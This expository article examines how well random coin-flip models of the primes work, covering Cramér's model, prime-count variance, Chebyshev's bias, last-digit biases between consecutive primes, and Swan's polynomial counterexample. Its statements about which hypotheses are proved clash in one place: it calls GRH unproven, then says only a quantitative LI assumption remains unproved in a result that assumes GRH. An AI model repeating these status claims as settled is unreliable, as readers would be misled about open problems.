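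Slow convergence to log² x explains only part of the shortfall. Kourbatov proved that, for large x, the longest gap in Cramér's model approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard law for extreme values, with a spread of about log x. Up to 4 × 10^18, the model's longest gap should be around 1,650, give or take about 55. The model predicts about 37 gaps longer than 1,476 in that range, and the primes have none. So the record gaps between primes in this range are shorter than the uncorrected model predicts, whereas Granville's correction implies that they should eventually be longer.

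Granville and Lumley attribute part of the shortfall to using limiting formulas for fairly small numbers, and they know of no good reason for the rest. The constant 1.123 comes from a shortage of survivors that has not yet appeared among numbers of this size, where Maier's windows still contain slightly more survivors than average.

Granville and Lumley fitted the records with curves of the form a log² x + b log x · log log x + c log x. They tried both 1 and 1.123 for a, and either value fits closely once b and c are adjusted, so we cannot tell from the existing data which is correct. Searching somewhat further would not help much, because the two lower-order terms still matter when x is very large. Granville and Lumley's favourite curve stays below Cadwell's until x is about 10^44, and does not exceed it by 5% until about 10^90.

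## Can any model built from independent coins be right?

Granville's sieved model flips coins only for numbers with no small prime factors, and it reproduces the irregularities that Maier found. But the coins are still independent, so the model is too irregular over long ranges. The number of primes up to x, or in a long interval, stays closer to its average than it would with independent coins. Deleting the multiples of small primes hardly changes this difference.

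### The count of all primes up to x

The calculation is simplest if each prime p counts as log p instead of 1, which makes the weighted count up to x close to x. In Cramér's model, n contributes log n with probability 1/log n and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has mean 1 and variance log n − 1. The variances of independent coins add, so the weighted count up to x has variance about x(log x − 2). Averaged over all x up to X, the squared error is of order X log X.

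The typical error is smaller for the real primes than in the model. As Pintz recounts, Cramér proved in 1920, assuming RH, that the average squared error up to X is at most a constant times X, so the typical error is at most of order √X. The model gives √(X log X).

The proof starts from the sum of waves in Riemann's formula. Under RH, a zero at height γ contributes a wave of amplitude about √x/γ. Squaring the sum gives a product for every pair of waves. When we average over x, the products of waves with clearly different frequencies mostly cancel, which leaves each wave's product with itself and with its near neighbours. The nth zero lies at a height of about 2πn/log n, and Brent bounds the total by a constant times X ∑ (log n)³/n². This sum is finite, so the bound has no factor of log X.

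If all the zeros are simple, the squared error averages 0.046x on a logarithmic scale. Riemann's formula also counts powers of primes, however, and the squares of primes add about √x to the total. The primes alone therefore fall short of x by about √x on average, which raises their mean squared error to about 1.05x. Brent calculated the squared error at powers of ten:

| x | Squared error of the primes, divided by x | Variance in Cramér's model, divided by x |
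|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1.08 | 7.2 |
| 10^5 | 0.99 | 9.5 |
| 10^6 | 2.30 | 11.8 |
| 10^7 | 2.32 | 14.1 |
| 10^8 | 1.50 | 16.4 |

(Brent's slides also list the ratio of the two quantities, but those figures are too small. They appear to use x(log x − 1)² as the variance.)

The difference also appears in the ordinary count of primes. Up to a trillion, the model's typical error is about 190,000, but the actual count is only 38,263 below li(x). Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the squares of primes, and a formula of Riemann's that allows for prime powers is off by only 1,476.

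Cramér proved his theorem about 15 years before he published the model it contradicts. Brent says it is unclear whether Cramér noticed. Pintz found the contradiction a few years after Maier's theorem appeared, but did not publish it until 2007. His argument works whether or not RH is true, since the model would also be wrong if RH were false. Now that the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified a proof of RH, Cramér's bound holds unconditionally.

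Pintz points out that this discrepancy is much smaller than Maier's but affects the whole range up to every large X, not just rare intervals.

The theorem concerns averages, so it does not limit the error at each x. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the error exceeds a constant times √x log log log x infinitely often. The best upper bound Pintz gives under RH is of order √x log² x, which is larger than the model's typical error. Hugh Montgomery conjectured that the true limit is of order √x (log log log x)². If so, the model's typical error is larger than the actual error at every large x.

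Weber (2021), in *Critical probabilistic characteristics of the Cramér model for primes and arithmetical properties*, questions another of the model's predictions about the error. In the model, the largest errors in the ordinary count reach about √(2x log log x / log x), but along a very sparse sequence such as x = 2^(2^k) they reach only √(2x log log log x / log x), because there are fewer chances for a large error. Weber knows of no corresponding result for the primes and leaves open whether this is a further defect of the model.

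### Why different coins do not help

Pintz also investigated whether a better choice of coins could solve the problem. In this kind of model, the candidates can be any set of numbers from x/2 to x that includes all the primes in that range. They could be all the integers, as in Cramér's model, or the numbers left after deleting multiples of small primes. Each candidate counts as prime independently, with a probability p that makes the expected number of primes correct, and every other number counts as composite. This probability is practically the same for all candidates because log n hardly changes over the range.

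Let m be the expected number of primes, which is about x/(2 log x). The variance of the count is m(1 − p). Since m is fixed, we can reduce the variance only by raising p towards 1, which means using fewer candidates. To match the primes, the variance has to be at most of order x/log² x, so 1 − p has to be at most of order 1/log x. The model can therefore work only if almost all its candidates are already prime, with the fraction of composites tending to 0 as x grows.

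Near 10^18, the variance in Cramér's model is 97.6% of m. Deleting the multiples of all primes up to 31 reduces it only to 84%. If we delete every number with a prime factor up to x^(1/3), the only candidates left are primes and products of two primes, with about 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69 candidates for each prime. The probability p is then 59%, so the variance is still 41% of m, however large x is.

Giving the candidates unequal probabilities would not help either. The variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the numbers, which is small only if nearly every p is close to 0 or 1.

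The sieved model can reproduce Maier's irregularities because they depend on where the candidates are. The excess variance comes from the coin flips themselves. To remove it, a random model needs dependence between numbers, so that a surplus of primes in one place makes a shortage elsewhere more likely.

### The spread of counts in intervals

The same problem appears in intervals of length h that start near N. In Cramér's model, the weighted count in such an interval has a variance of about h log N. Daniel Goldston and Montgomery, and later Montgomery and Soundararajan, conjectured that the variance for the primes is about h log(N/h). This is smaller by the factor

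log(N/h) / log N.

If h = N^α, the factor is 1 − α. For h = √N it is 1/2, so Cramér's model overstates the variance by a factor of 2. Near 10^18, for example, an interval of a billion numbers contains about 24 million primes on average. The standard deviation is about 4,900 in Cramér's model and about 3,400 according to the conjecture.

The formula fits what happens in very short and very long intervals. When h is close to log N, log h is negligible compared with log N, so the model's Poisson law for short intervals is unaffected. When h is a fixed fraction of N, log(N/h) is a constant and the variance is of order N, as in Cramér's theorem.

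Montgomery and Soundararajan also conjecture that the counts follow a normal distribution for h between (log N)^(1+δ) and N^(1−δ), for any small δ > 0. The model would then predict the correct shape for the distribution but the wrong width. Maier's exceptional intervals are rare, but Montgomery and Soundararajan conclude that here the model is "actually inaccurate on average".

### Many tiny correlations

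Soundararajan derives the smaller variance from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. The square of the weighted count is a sum over pairs of positions in the interval. Pairing each position with itself contributes about h log N on average, the same as in Cramér's model. If the numbers were independent, pairs of different positions would contribute about h², which is the square of the mean and cancels when we subtract it. For the primes, each such pair is weighted by its singular series, and together these pairs contribute about h² − h log h. Subtracting the square of the mean therefore leaves a variance of about h log N − h log h, or h log(N/h).

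The singular series averages 1 in the limit, as Gallagher proved, but in a window of length h the average is lower by roughly (log h)/h. For a window of a billion numbers, that is about two parts in 100 million. This correlation is too small to detect in an individual pair, but the number of pairs grows like h², so together they remove h log h from the variance. When h = √N, that reduction is half the variance in Cramér's model.

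This correlation comes from divisibility. An interval of length h contains almost the same number of multiples of a prime p wherever it starts, provided h is much larger than p, so deleting those multiples removes about as many numbers from every interval. Each prime up to about h makes the counts more even in this way. Larger primes do so much less, because the interval is too short to contain a full cycle of their remainders. The sieved model deletes only the multiples of primes up to about log N and uses coin flips in place of the larger primes, so it loses most of the effect.

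### The same variance from the zeros

Riemann's formula leads to the same variance by another route. The error in the count between x and x + h is the sum of the changes in all the waves between those two points. A wave from a zero at height γ well below N/h completes only a small part of a cycle in that distance, so it changes by at most about h/√N. There are roughly (N/h) log(N/h) such zeros, apart from a constant factor. If the waves are uncorrelated, their squares add, giving about

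(h²/N) × (N/h) log(N/h) = h log(N/h).

Including the faster waves, whose amplitudes shrink as γ grows, makes the constant factor exactly 1. The term log(N/h) therefore reflects how closely the zeros are packed at height N/h.

The assumption that the waves are uncorrelated is essentially Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, which describes the spacing between zeros. Freeman Dyson noticed that the eigenvalues of certain random matrices have similar spacings. Treating the waves as uncorrelated gives a different variance from treating the integers as independent, and the numerical evidence supports the variance from the waves.

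Sanchis-Lozano (2018), in *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes*, counted primes in large sets of equal intervals at heights from 10^7 to 10^14. For intervals of between about 100 and 100,000 numbers, he found that the variance of the ordinary count, divided by its mean, was close to

1 − (log h + 1.417) / log N.

The constant 1.417 has an uncertainty of 0.018, and its theoretical value is about 1.415. For N = 10^10 and h = √N = 10^5, the formula gives 0.44 and Cramér's model gives 0.96, so the model overstates the variance by slightly more than a factor of 2.

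### What is proved and what is not

Goldston and Montgomery showed that, assuming RH, a strong form of the pair correlation conjecture is equivalent to the variance formula for intervals. The proof of RH makes this equivalence unconditional, but it proves neither statement. *Almost primes in short intervals and averages of long Dirichlet polynomial approximations* (November 2026) still treats pair correlation as a conjecture.

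RH implies an upper bound on the variance of order h(1 + log(N/h))². Brent takes this bound from Soundararajan's lectures. If h = N/log N, the bound is of order h(log log N)², so under RH Cramér's variance of h log N is too large. If h = √N, the bound is of order h log² N. This exceeds Cramér's variance, so the factor of 2 remains a conjecture.

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture would not quite settle that case either. Even if its formula holds with errors of about √x for all the patterns involved, Soundararajan's calculation is valid only for h up to N^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. For intervals shorter than every power of N but much longer than log N, Montgomery and Soundararajan show that a strong form of the conjecture implies the same normal distribution as Cramér's model.

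The small shortfall in the average singular series slightly affects even shorter intervals. *Biases in the distribution of primes in short intervals* (2026) assumes a uniform Hardy–Littlewood conjecture and uses the shortfall to calculate corrections to the Poisson law in intervals of length λ log N.

### Twin primes look more random

In 1975 Brent plotted the errors in the best approximations to the numbers of primes and twin primes. The error for primes oscillated rapidly and crossed zero many times, while the error for twin primes drifted slowly, as a running total of coin flips would.

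He later tested this impression by dividing ranges of ten million numbers into 1,000 blocks of 10,000 and counting the primes in each block. For each block, he squared the difference between the count and its expected value and divided by the expected value, then added up the results. For independent coins, the total should be close to 1,000. The next table gives the probability that coins would produce a total as low as his. For twin primes, the expected values include the Hardy–Littlewood factor of 1.32.

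| Start of range | Primes | Twin primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 × 10^−96 | 4.5 × 10^−18 |
| 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^−76 | 5.3 × 10^−11 |
| 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^−58 | 5.3 × 10^−8 |
| 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^−35 | 0.037 |
| 10^10 | 8.7 × 10^−31 | 0.00013 |

Both sequences are too evenly spread to come from independent coins, but the twin primes are much closer to passing the test. The probabilities in the last row correspond to totals of about 570 for primes and 845 for twin primes. The conjectured variance for primes gives a total of about 540, so Brent's test supports the conjecture too.

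Brent attributes the difference to the zeros of the zeta function, which constrain the primes but do not seem to constrain the twin primes similarly. Divisibility should still make twin primes somewhat more regular, since both members of a pair avoid multiples of small primes. A rough calculation from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture suggests that this lowers the variance of twin-prime counts by a fraction of about ½(log h/log N)², compared with log h/log N for primes. For h = √N, the reduction is one eighth for twin primes and one half for primes. This would explain why the twin primes in Brent's test are less regular than the primes but more regular than coin flips.

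His test of the total count of twin primes was inconclusive. At powers of ten between 10^4 and 10^8, the squared error ranged from 0.02 to 1.08 times the value expected from independent coins.

### Does the random sieve model do better?

Pintz's argument does not apply to the random sieve model of Banks and colleagues because the numbers in that model are not independent. Each random choice of a remainder affects the whole number line.

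Banks and colleagues recommend their model "especially for studying local statistics such as gaps". They prove that the number of members in an interval of length y near x has variance at most a constant times y/log x. This bound has the same order as the variance in Cramér's model, but the model's actual variance could be much smaller.

A rough calculation suggests that the model corrects the variance in moderately long intervals but not in the longest ones. It sieves by primes up to about N^0.56, and for intervals up to that length, its pairs have practically the same singular series as pairs of primes. Its variance there should therefore match the conjecture, including the factor of 1/2 at h = √N. In longer intervals, the variance falls more slowly than conjectured. For the total count up to N, it is about 14% of Cramér's, still too large by a factor of order log N.

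The remaining variance comes mostly from the largest primes in the sieve. Each one deletes the surviving numbers that have a randomly chosen remainder, and how many there are depends on the remainder. The sieve of Eratosthenes always deletes the numbers with remainder 0, so it has no such randomness.

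## Why do primes favour some remainders over others?

Modelling the primes with independent coin flips gives every permitted remainder the same chance, which leads to two false predictions. Each prime above 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, and if we flip the same coin for every odd number, each remainder should be ahead in the count about half the time. The model also predicts that the last digit of one prime has very little to do with the last digit of the next.

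### Chebyshev's bias

Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that there seem to be more primes of the form 4k + 3 than of the form 4k + 1. The counts below come from Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races*. The last column gives half the number of odd primes up to √x, which explains the lead.

| x | Primes 4k + 3 | Primes 4k + 1 | Lead | Half the odd primes up to √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
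| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 1,136 | 1,125 | 11 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 2,583 | 2,549 | 34 | 23.5 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 32 |

Primes of the form 4k + 1 first outnumber those of the form 4k + 3 at 26,861, but the next prime, 26,863, makes the counts equal again. The 4k + 1 primes do not lead again until 616,841.

The lead of 25 among primes up to 100,000 is small, since with independent coin flips the two counts would typically differ by about 93. The coin-flip model does not explain why the same remainder is nearly always ahead.

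The squares of primes cause the bias. Riemann's method counts each prime as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, each cube as 1/3 and so on, because these are the coefficients in the logarithm of Euler's product. With these weights, the totals for the two remainders differ only by a sum of waves, one for each zero of a Dirichlet L-function, and the waves average to zero.

The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so the squares of odd primes all count towards the total for 4k + 1. Together they contribute half the number of odd primes up to √x, or about √x/log x. Higher powers are too rare to matter. The weighted totals are equal on average, so primes of the form 4k + 1 must fall short of those of the form 4k + 3 by about √x/log x on average.

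GRH implies that the lead of the primes 4k + 3, divided by √x/log x, is approximately

1 + 2 ∑ sin(γ log x)/γ,

where γ runs over the heights of the zeros of the L-function 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The 1 comes from the squares. The lowest zero has height 6.02, so its wave swings between −0.33 and 0.33. Even if the five lowest waves all reached their minimum together, they would add up to only −0.91 and would not cancel the 1.

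This bias is visible only because the prime counts fluctuate less than coin flips would. With coin flips, the difference between the counts would fluctuate by about √(x/log x), and a bias of √x/log x would become negligible by comparison as x grows.

The same reasoning predicts that, for other divisors, the remainders that squares can leave will have fewer primes. Granville and Martin's tables show more primes of the form 3k + 2 than 3k + 1, and more primes ending in 3 or 7 than in 1 or 9. Every odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, and there are fewer primes of the form 8k + 1 than in any of the other three classes.

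### How often the lead holds

John Littlewood's methods of 1914 show that there are arbitrarily large x up to which primes of the form 4k + 1 outnumber those of the form 4k + 3. In 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured that the share of x up to X for which the 4k + 3 primes lead still tends to 100% as X grows.

Jerzy Kaczorowski and Peter Sarnak independently disproved the conjecture in the 1990s, assuming GRH. The waves repeat in log x, not in x, so a period in which 4k + 1 leads may run from some y to 1.01y, however large y is. Such a period contains about 1% of all the numbers up to its end, so the share keeps fluctuating and has no limit.

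Rubinstein and Sarnak (1994), in *Chebyshev's Bias*, gave each x the weight 1/x instead, so that the numbers from 1,000 to 2,000 count as much as those from a billion to two billion. They found that the primes of the form 4k + 3 lead 99.59% of the time in this logarithmic measure. If independent coin flips decided the remainders, each would lead 50% of the time in the same measure.

To get this figure, they assumed that the waves behave like independent random quantities when x is chosen at random on a logarithmic scale. They then combined the distributions of the individual waves, using thousands of computed zeros.

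We can estimate the strength of a bias from the variance of the sum of waves. If no zeros coincide, the variance equals the sum of 1/|ρ|² over the zeros ρ. The next table uses the values of that sum from *The centre of mass of the primes and a reflection of Chebyshev's bias* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026). In all three comparisons the average lead is 1 in units of √x/log x.

| Usual leader | Variance | Average lead in standard deviations | Share of time ahead | First x at which it falls behind |
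|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k + 3 over 4k + 1 | 0.156 | 2.5 | 99.59% | 26,861 |
| 3k + 2 over 3k + 1 | 0.113 | 3.0 | 99.90% | 608,981,813,029 |
| li(x) over π(x) | 0.046 | 4.7 | 99.999973% | Probably near 1.4 × 10^316 |

The bias generally weakens as the divisor grows. Rubinstein and Sarnak compared the primes whose remainders are squares with those whose remainders are not. The non-squares lead 97.8% of the time for the divisor 7 and 91.7% for 11, and the figure tends to 50% for large prime divisors. This is because more zeros contribute to the waves as the divisor grows, which increases the waves' variance, while the push from the squares stays the same.

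There is no bias between two remainders that are both squares or both non-squares. But Greg Martin and Andrey Feuerverger found that among three such remainders, some orderings can be more common than others. For primes that leave remainders 3, 5 and 7 on division by 8, the order 3, 5, 7 from most to fewest occurs 19.3% of the time, but 5, 3, 7 occurs only 14.1% of the time.

### What remains unproved

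Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed GRH and the linear independence hypothesis (LI). Under LI, a combination of the heights γ with integer coefficients equals zero only if all the coefficients are zero. If one height were the sum of two others, for example, their three waves would keep a fixed relation and could reach their extremes together more often than independent waves would.

GRH and LI are both still unproven. GRH alone implies that the lead, in units of √x/log x, has a limiting distribution, and that each of the two remainders modulo 4 leads for a positive share of the time. It does not imply that this share converges to a definite value, but *Chebyshev's bias for analytic L-functions* (2017) proves that it does under a weaker form of LI.

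The table's variances also give a weaker result without LI. Waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated, even if they are not independent. So if no zeros coincide, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, shows that the primes 4k + 3 lead at least 86% of the time. Raising this to 99.59% requires LI.

Rubinstein and Sarnak believe LI mainly because "there is no reason to suspect that different zeros satisfy any relations". The figure of 99.59% therefore also depends on a presumption of independence, but between waves instead of integers. That presumption can fail for polynomials over finite fields, and *Ties in Function Field Prime Races* (2026) cites work on exceptional cases in which one class is always ahead or the bias is reversed.

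Other recent papers avoid assuming LI by changing what they count. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) gives each prime p the weight 1/√p. The squares of primes then push the totals apart by about ½ log log x, which grows without limit, while the waves usually remain small. GRH alone implies that the non-square remainder leads for 100% of x in the ordinary sense, though exceptions may exist.

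Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi compare the average of log p over all primes up to x with the value it would have if the primes followed li(x) exactly. RH implies that, for large x, this average is below its predicted value only when π(x) is at least 1.95√x/log x below li(x), which is nearly twice the usual shortfall. The average therefore cannot be below its predicted value when π(x) exceeds li(x). If LI is also true, the two events are equally rare in logarithmic measure.

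### The count that stays below li(x)

Comparing π(x) with li(x) shows how long data can mislead. Granville and Martin list π(x) at every power of ten from 10^8 to 10^22, and li(x) is larger every time. The difference grows at each step, from 753 to more than 1.9 billion. Bailleul, Hayani and Untrau (2026) report in *A Wasserstein metric approach to generalized Skewes' numbers. I. Prime number races* that direct calculations show π(x) does not exceed li(x) anywhere up to 10^19.

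But Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) exceeds li(x) infinitely often. His proof did not show where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming RH, showed that it happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Carter Bays and Richard Hudson lowered the bound to about 1.39 × 10^316 in 1999 by adding up the waves from computed zeros. Number theorists think the first crossing is probably near that value.

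The squares of primes also cause this bias. Subtracting ½ li(√x) from li(x) to allow for them removes most of the excess. At x = 10^22, the error drops from 1.9 billion to 127 million and changes sign.

The lead of li(x) lasts much longer than the lead of the primes 4k + 3 because the zeros of the zeta function start higher up, at 14.13, which makes the waves smaller. Even if the twenty lowest waves all reached their extremes together, they would add up to only 0.98, too little to cancel the 1.

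The wait can be even less predictable for other comparisons. Daniel Fiorilli conjectured a formula for roughly when the primes with square remainders modulo q first get ahead, for certain q with many prime factors. The formula depends only on the distinct prime factors of q and the number of square roots of 1 modulo q. Bailleul and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing values of q for which every prime in a long initial run leaves a non-square remainder. The primes with square remainders can therefore first get ahead later than any fixed formula of this kind allows.

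They also prove upper bounds on the first crossing for two given remainders, assuming GRH and a quantitative version of LI. The quantitative version limits how close a combination of heights can come to zero, and only this assumption is now unproved.

*Chebyshev Bias for Largest Prime Factors* (2026) describes a similar lead that no one has yet explained fully. For n up to 3 × 10^10, the largest prime factor of n has the form 4k + 3 in 15,029,024,755 cases and 4k + 1 in 14,970,975,209. The form 4k + 3 leads throughout this range, but nobody knows which form leads in the long run.

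### Last digits of consecutive primes

The second bias is much larger. In *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) counted how often each pair of last digits occurs in consecutive primes, using the first hundred million primes. If all sixteen pairs were equally common, each would occur about 6.25 million times.

| Last digit | Next prime ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
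|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

A prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only 18.5% of the time, instead of 25%. Repeats are just as scarce for the other digits. But the four row totals are all within 600 of 25 million, so Chebyshev's bias is negligible here.

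Symmetric coins produce part of this shortage. After a prime ending in 1, the next candidates end in 3, 7 and 9, and each has a chance to be prime before the next number ending in 1. Near the hundred-millionth prime, which is about two billion, a number with a permitted last digit is prime about 12% of the time. With independent coins, the next prime would end in 3 about 30% of the time, in 7 about 26%, in 9 about 23% and in 1 between 20% and 21%. Terence Tao also got about 20% from a similar calculation, reported in the blog post *Bias In The Primes*.

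This leaves roughly a third of the shortage unexplained. The coins also give the wrong pattern for the other digits, since among the actual primes 7 follows 1 slightly more often than 3 does. A revised version of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) relates this to the most common gap in the range, 6, which takes a last digit of 1 to 7. A repeated digit requires a gap that is a multiple of 10, and only every third multiple of 10 is also a multiple of 3.

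### How the singular series produces the bias

We can estimate how often each pair of last digits occurs in consecutive primes by starting from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. It gives how often n and n + h are both prime, including the singular series, a factor that corrects for divisibility by small primes. Every number between them must also be composite, which has probability about e^(−h/log x) for primes near x, so only differences up to a few times log x matter. For each pair of last digits, we add up the estimates for all the differences h that produce it.

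The bias comes from the same small deficit in the average singular series that makes prime counts vary less than coin flips would. It depends on which differences between primes the deficit affects.

The correction factor for each prime p averages 1 over a full cycle of differences h and is largest when p divides h. The difference h = 0 would have the largest factor for every p, but two different primes can't differ by 0. In a range from −H to H, the product of its factors over the primes up to about H would be of order log H, by Mertens's theorem. Leaving it out makes the sum over the remaining differences too small by a multiple of log H.

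Zero is a multiple of 10, so this whole deficit falls on the multiples of 10, which are the differences between primes with the same last digit. When H is about log x, the deficit is of order log log x. The range contains about (log x)/10 multiples of 10, so repeated last digits are less common than average by a fraction of order (log log x)/log x.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan calculated the constants. They assigned each number a 1 if it is prime and a 0 if not, wrote this value as its expected value plus a deviation, and expanded the product. Terms without deviations make all pairs of remainders equally common, and terms with one deviation vanish. Terms with two deviations give sums of the singular series over pairs, which produce the bias. Terms with three or more should be smaller, judging by Montgomery and Soundararajan's earlier estimates.

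The result is a conjecture for any divisor q. The number of primes up to x with remainder a whose successor has remainder b should be

(li(x)/φ(q)²) × (1 + c₁ log log x/log x + c₂/log x),

with an error in the bracket of order at most (log x)^(−7/4). The constant c₁ is −(φ(q) − 1)/2 when a = b and 1/2 otherwise. For last digits, φ(10) = 4, so repeats have c₁ = −3/2 and all other pairs have c₁ = +1/2. The constant c₂ depends on the pair and is about −0.34 for repeated last digits.

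The coins' effect shrinks like 1/log x, without the factor log log x, so it accounts for a shrinking share of the bias as x grows. But log log x grows so slowly that the effect remains important for all primes within reach of computers.

### Why nobody had predicted it

Hardy and Littlewood published their conjecture in 1923, so the information needed to predict this bias had been available for over ninety years. Montgomery and Soundararajan had also worked out the small deficit in the average singular series by 2004.

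A few people had seen signs of the bias in the meantime. Knapowski and Turán guessed in a 1977 paper that the four pairs of remainders modulo 4 are not equally likely. Chung-Ming Ko published numerical evidence for small divisors in 2002. In 2011 Avner Ash and three colleagues wrote the frequencies as a large sum of singular series, but could not tell from this whether the bias disappears in the limit.

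A lecture by Tadashi Tokieda on surprising facts about probability prompted Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover Prime Conspiracy* (2016), Lemke Oliver was shocked when Soundararajan showed him the first counts, and he extended the search to 400 billion primes.

The bias therefore contradicts the intuition that successive primes are independent, but it is consistent with the accepted conjecture about primes. Number theorists had used that conjecture mainly to justify the coin model's predictions on average, and had rarely asked how large the next correction would be.

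Very little about these patterns has been proved. Daniel Shiu showed that any permitted remainder occurs in arbitrarily long runs of consecutive primes. James Maynard showed that, for any given length, a positive proportion of all primes begin such a run. These theorems don't show that repeats are less common than other pairs, or that all pairs become equally common in the limit.

### How slowly it fades

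The formula gives the following shares of primes ending in 1 that are followed by another prime ending in 1. The actual shares come from Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's counts.

| Primes up to | Share from the formula | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| 10^12 | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| 10^100 | 24.1% | – |
| 10^1000 | 24.9% | – |

Before simplifying their formula, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan had an integral that fits better. At 10^12, it gives 19.8%.

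Chebyshev's bias fades much faster, as a proportion of the primes, than the bias between consecutive primes, since a lead of √x/log x among about x/log x primes is a fraction of only 1/√x. It also reverses infinitely often, whereas Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan conjecture that, modulo 3 or 4, a change of remainder is more common than a repeat at every x from 5 onwards.

The conjecture's finer predictions are harder to check. It implies that a prime ending in 1 should be followed more often by one ending in 3 than by one ending in 7. In the counts, the opposite is true for all x from 41,231 to about 5.08 × 10^11, after which the predicted order appears. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan attribute the delay to terms of relative size (log log x/log x)², which their formula leaves out.

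## Can a model that is right about every small prime still fail?

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture corrects Cramér's model to account for divisibility by every prime, and nobody has found an exception to it among the integers. But its natural analogue for polynomials over finite fields is false. In that setting, some formulas never produce a prime, although no divisibility test gives a reason to expect this.

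### Polynomials in place of integers

A finite field is a finite set of numbers that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo a prime p. Polynomials with coefficients in such a field behave much like integers. We can divide one by another with a remainder, and each factors in only one way into irreducible polynomials, which correspond to primes.

If the field has q elements, there are q^n polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1, and about one in n of them is irreducible. Since n is the logarithm of q^n to base q, this matches the density of the primes.

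The Bateman–Horn conjecture covers formulas such as n² + 1. To translate it to polynomials, we take a formula f(g) and let g run over all polynomials of degree n. A value of degree d should be irreducible with probability about 1/d. We correct for each irreducible polynomial π as we would for a prime, using the ratio of the share of values that π does not divide to the share of random polynomials that it does not divide.

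Keith Conrad, in *Irreducible Values of Polynomials* (2005), calls the result the Naive Conjecture. It fits the counts for many formulas.

### A formula with no irreducible values

The expression g^8 + u^3, where g is a polynomial in u with coefficients modulo 2, equals u^3 when g = 0 and u^3 + 1 when g = 1. These two values differ by 1, so no irreducible polynomial divides both, and therefore none divides every value of the expression.

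Every irreducible π divides the values of g^8 + u^3 exactly as often as it divides random polynomials. Modulo 2, (a + b)² = a² + b², so different remainders on division by π have different squares. Squaring therefore only rearranges the remainders, and so does taking the eighth power, which is squaring three times. So g^8 + u^3 is a multiple of π for exactly one remainder of g.

The correction is therefore 1 for every π, and the conjecture predicts about 2^n/(8n) irreducible values for g of degree n. This is about 6,550 for degree 20 and nearly doubles with each further degree.

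There are none at all. For g = 1 the value is

u^3 + 1 = (u + 1)(u^2 + u + 1).

For g = u + 1, the eighth power is u^8 + 1, and the value is

u^8 + u^3 + 1 = (u^3 + u + 1)(u^5 + u^3 + u^2 + u + 1).

Both values have two irreducible factors. If the constant term of g is 0, then u^3 divides the value. If the constant term is 1, the value always has an even number of irreducible factors, so it cannot be irreducible.

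### Why the number of factors is always even

The proof uses the discriminant of a polynomial, which is the product of the squared differences between its roots. The discriminant's square root is the product of the differences, which changes sign when we swap two roots.

Suppose first that q is odd and that h is a polynomial of degree d over the field with q elements, with r irreducible factors, none repeated. Raising to the qth power permutes the roots of h, moving the roots of each irreducible factor around a single cycle. This permutation has r cycles on d roots, so it preserves the sign of the product of the differences between pairs of roots exactly when d − r is even. The discriminant is the square of that product, so it is a square in the field exactly when d − r is even, and we can find the parity of r without factoring h.

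This test fails modulo 2, where every number is a square. In 1962 Richard Swan used a version that treats the coefficients 0 and 1 as ordinary integers and uses the discriminant D of the resulting polynomial. If h has leading coefficient 1 and no repeated factors, D leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 8, and r and d have the same parity exactly when the remainder is 1. For u^3 + 1, D is −27, which leaves remainder 5. The degree is 3, so the number of factors must be even, as we found.

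Now let g have degree n ≥ 1 and constant term 1, and write H for g^8 + u^3 with integer coefficients. Its degree is 8n, and for such a degree D equals the product of the derivative H′ over all the roots of H. The derivative is

H′ = 8g^7 g′ + 3u^2.

The eighth power contributes only a multiple of 8, which does not affect the remainder. That leaves the product of 3u² over the 8n roots, which equals 3^(8n) times the square of the product of the roots. The product of the roots is the constant term of H, which is 1, and 3^(8n) leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 because 3² does. So D leaves remainder 1 whatever g is, and since the degree 8n is even, the number of factors is also even.

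Conrad says that Swan's example was in print for more than 40 years before anyone connected it with the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. It belongs to a family that covers every finite field. Over a field with q elements, g^(4q) + u^(2q−1) has no irreducible values, although no irreducible polynomial divides them all.

### The bias in the Möbius function

The Möbius function μ is 0 for a polynomial with a repeated factor, and otherwise +1 if the number of irreducible factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Irreducible polynomials therefore have μ = −1. The Naive Conjecture rests on the unstated assumption that μ is +1 about as often as −1 among the values of a formula.

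In *Prime specialization in genus 0*, Conrad, Conrad and Gross (2008) traced the failures they had found by computer to a bias in μ. The table below gives examples from Conrad's summary. The last column is a correction that the three mathematicians calculated from μ.

| Formula | Coefficients modulo | Degree of g | Naive prediction | Irreducible values | Ratio | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
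| g^4 + u | 2 | 15 | 546 | 1,076 | 1.970 | 2 |
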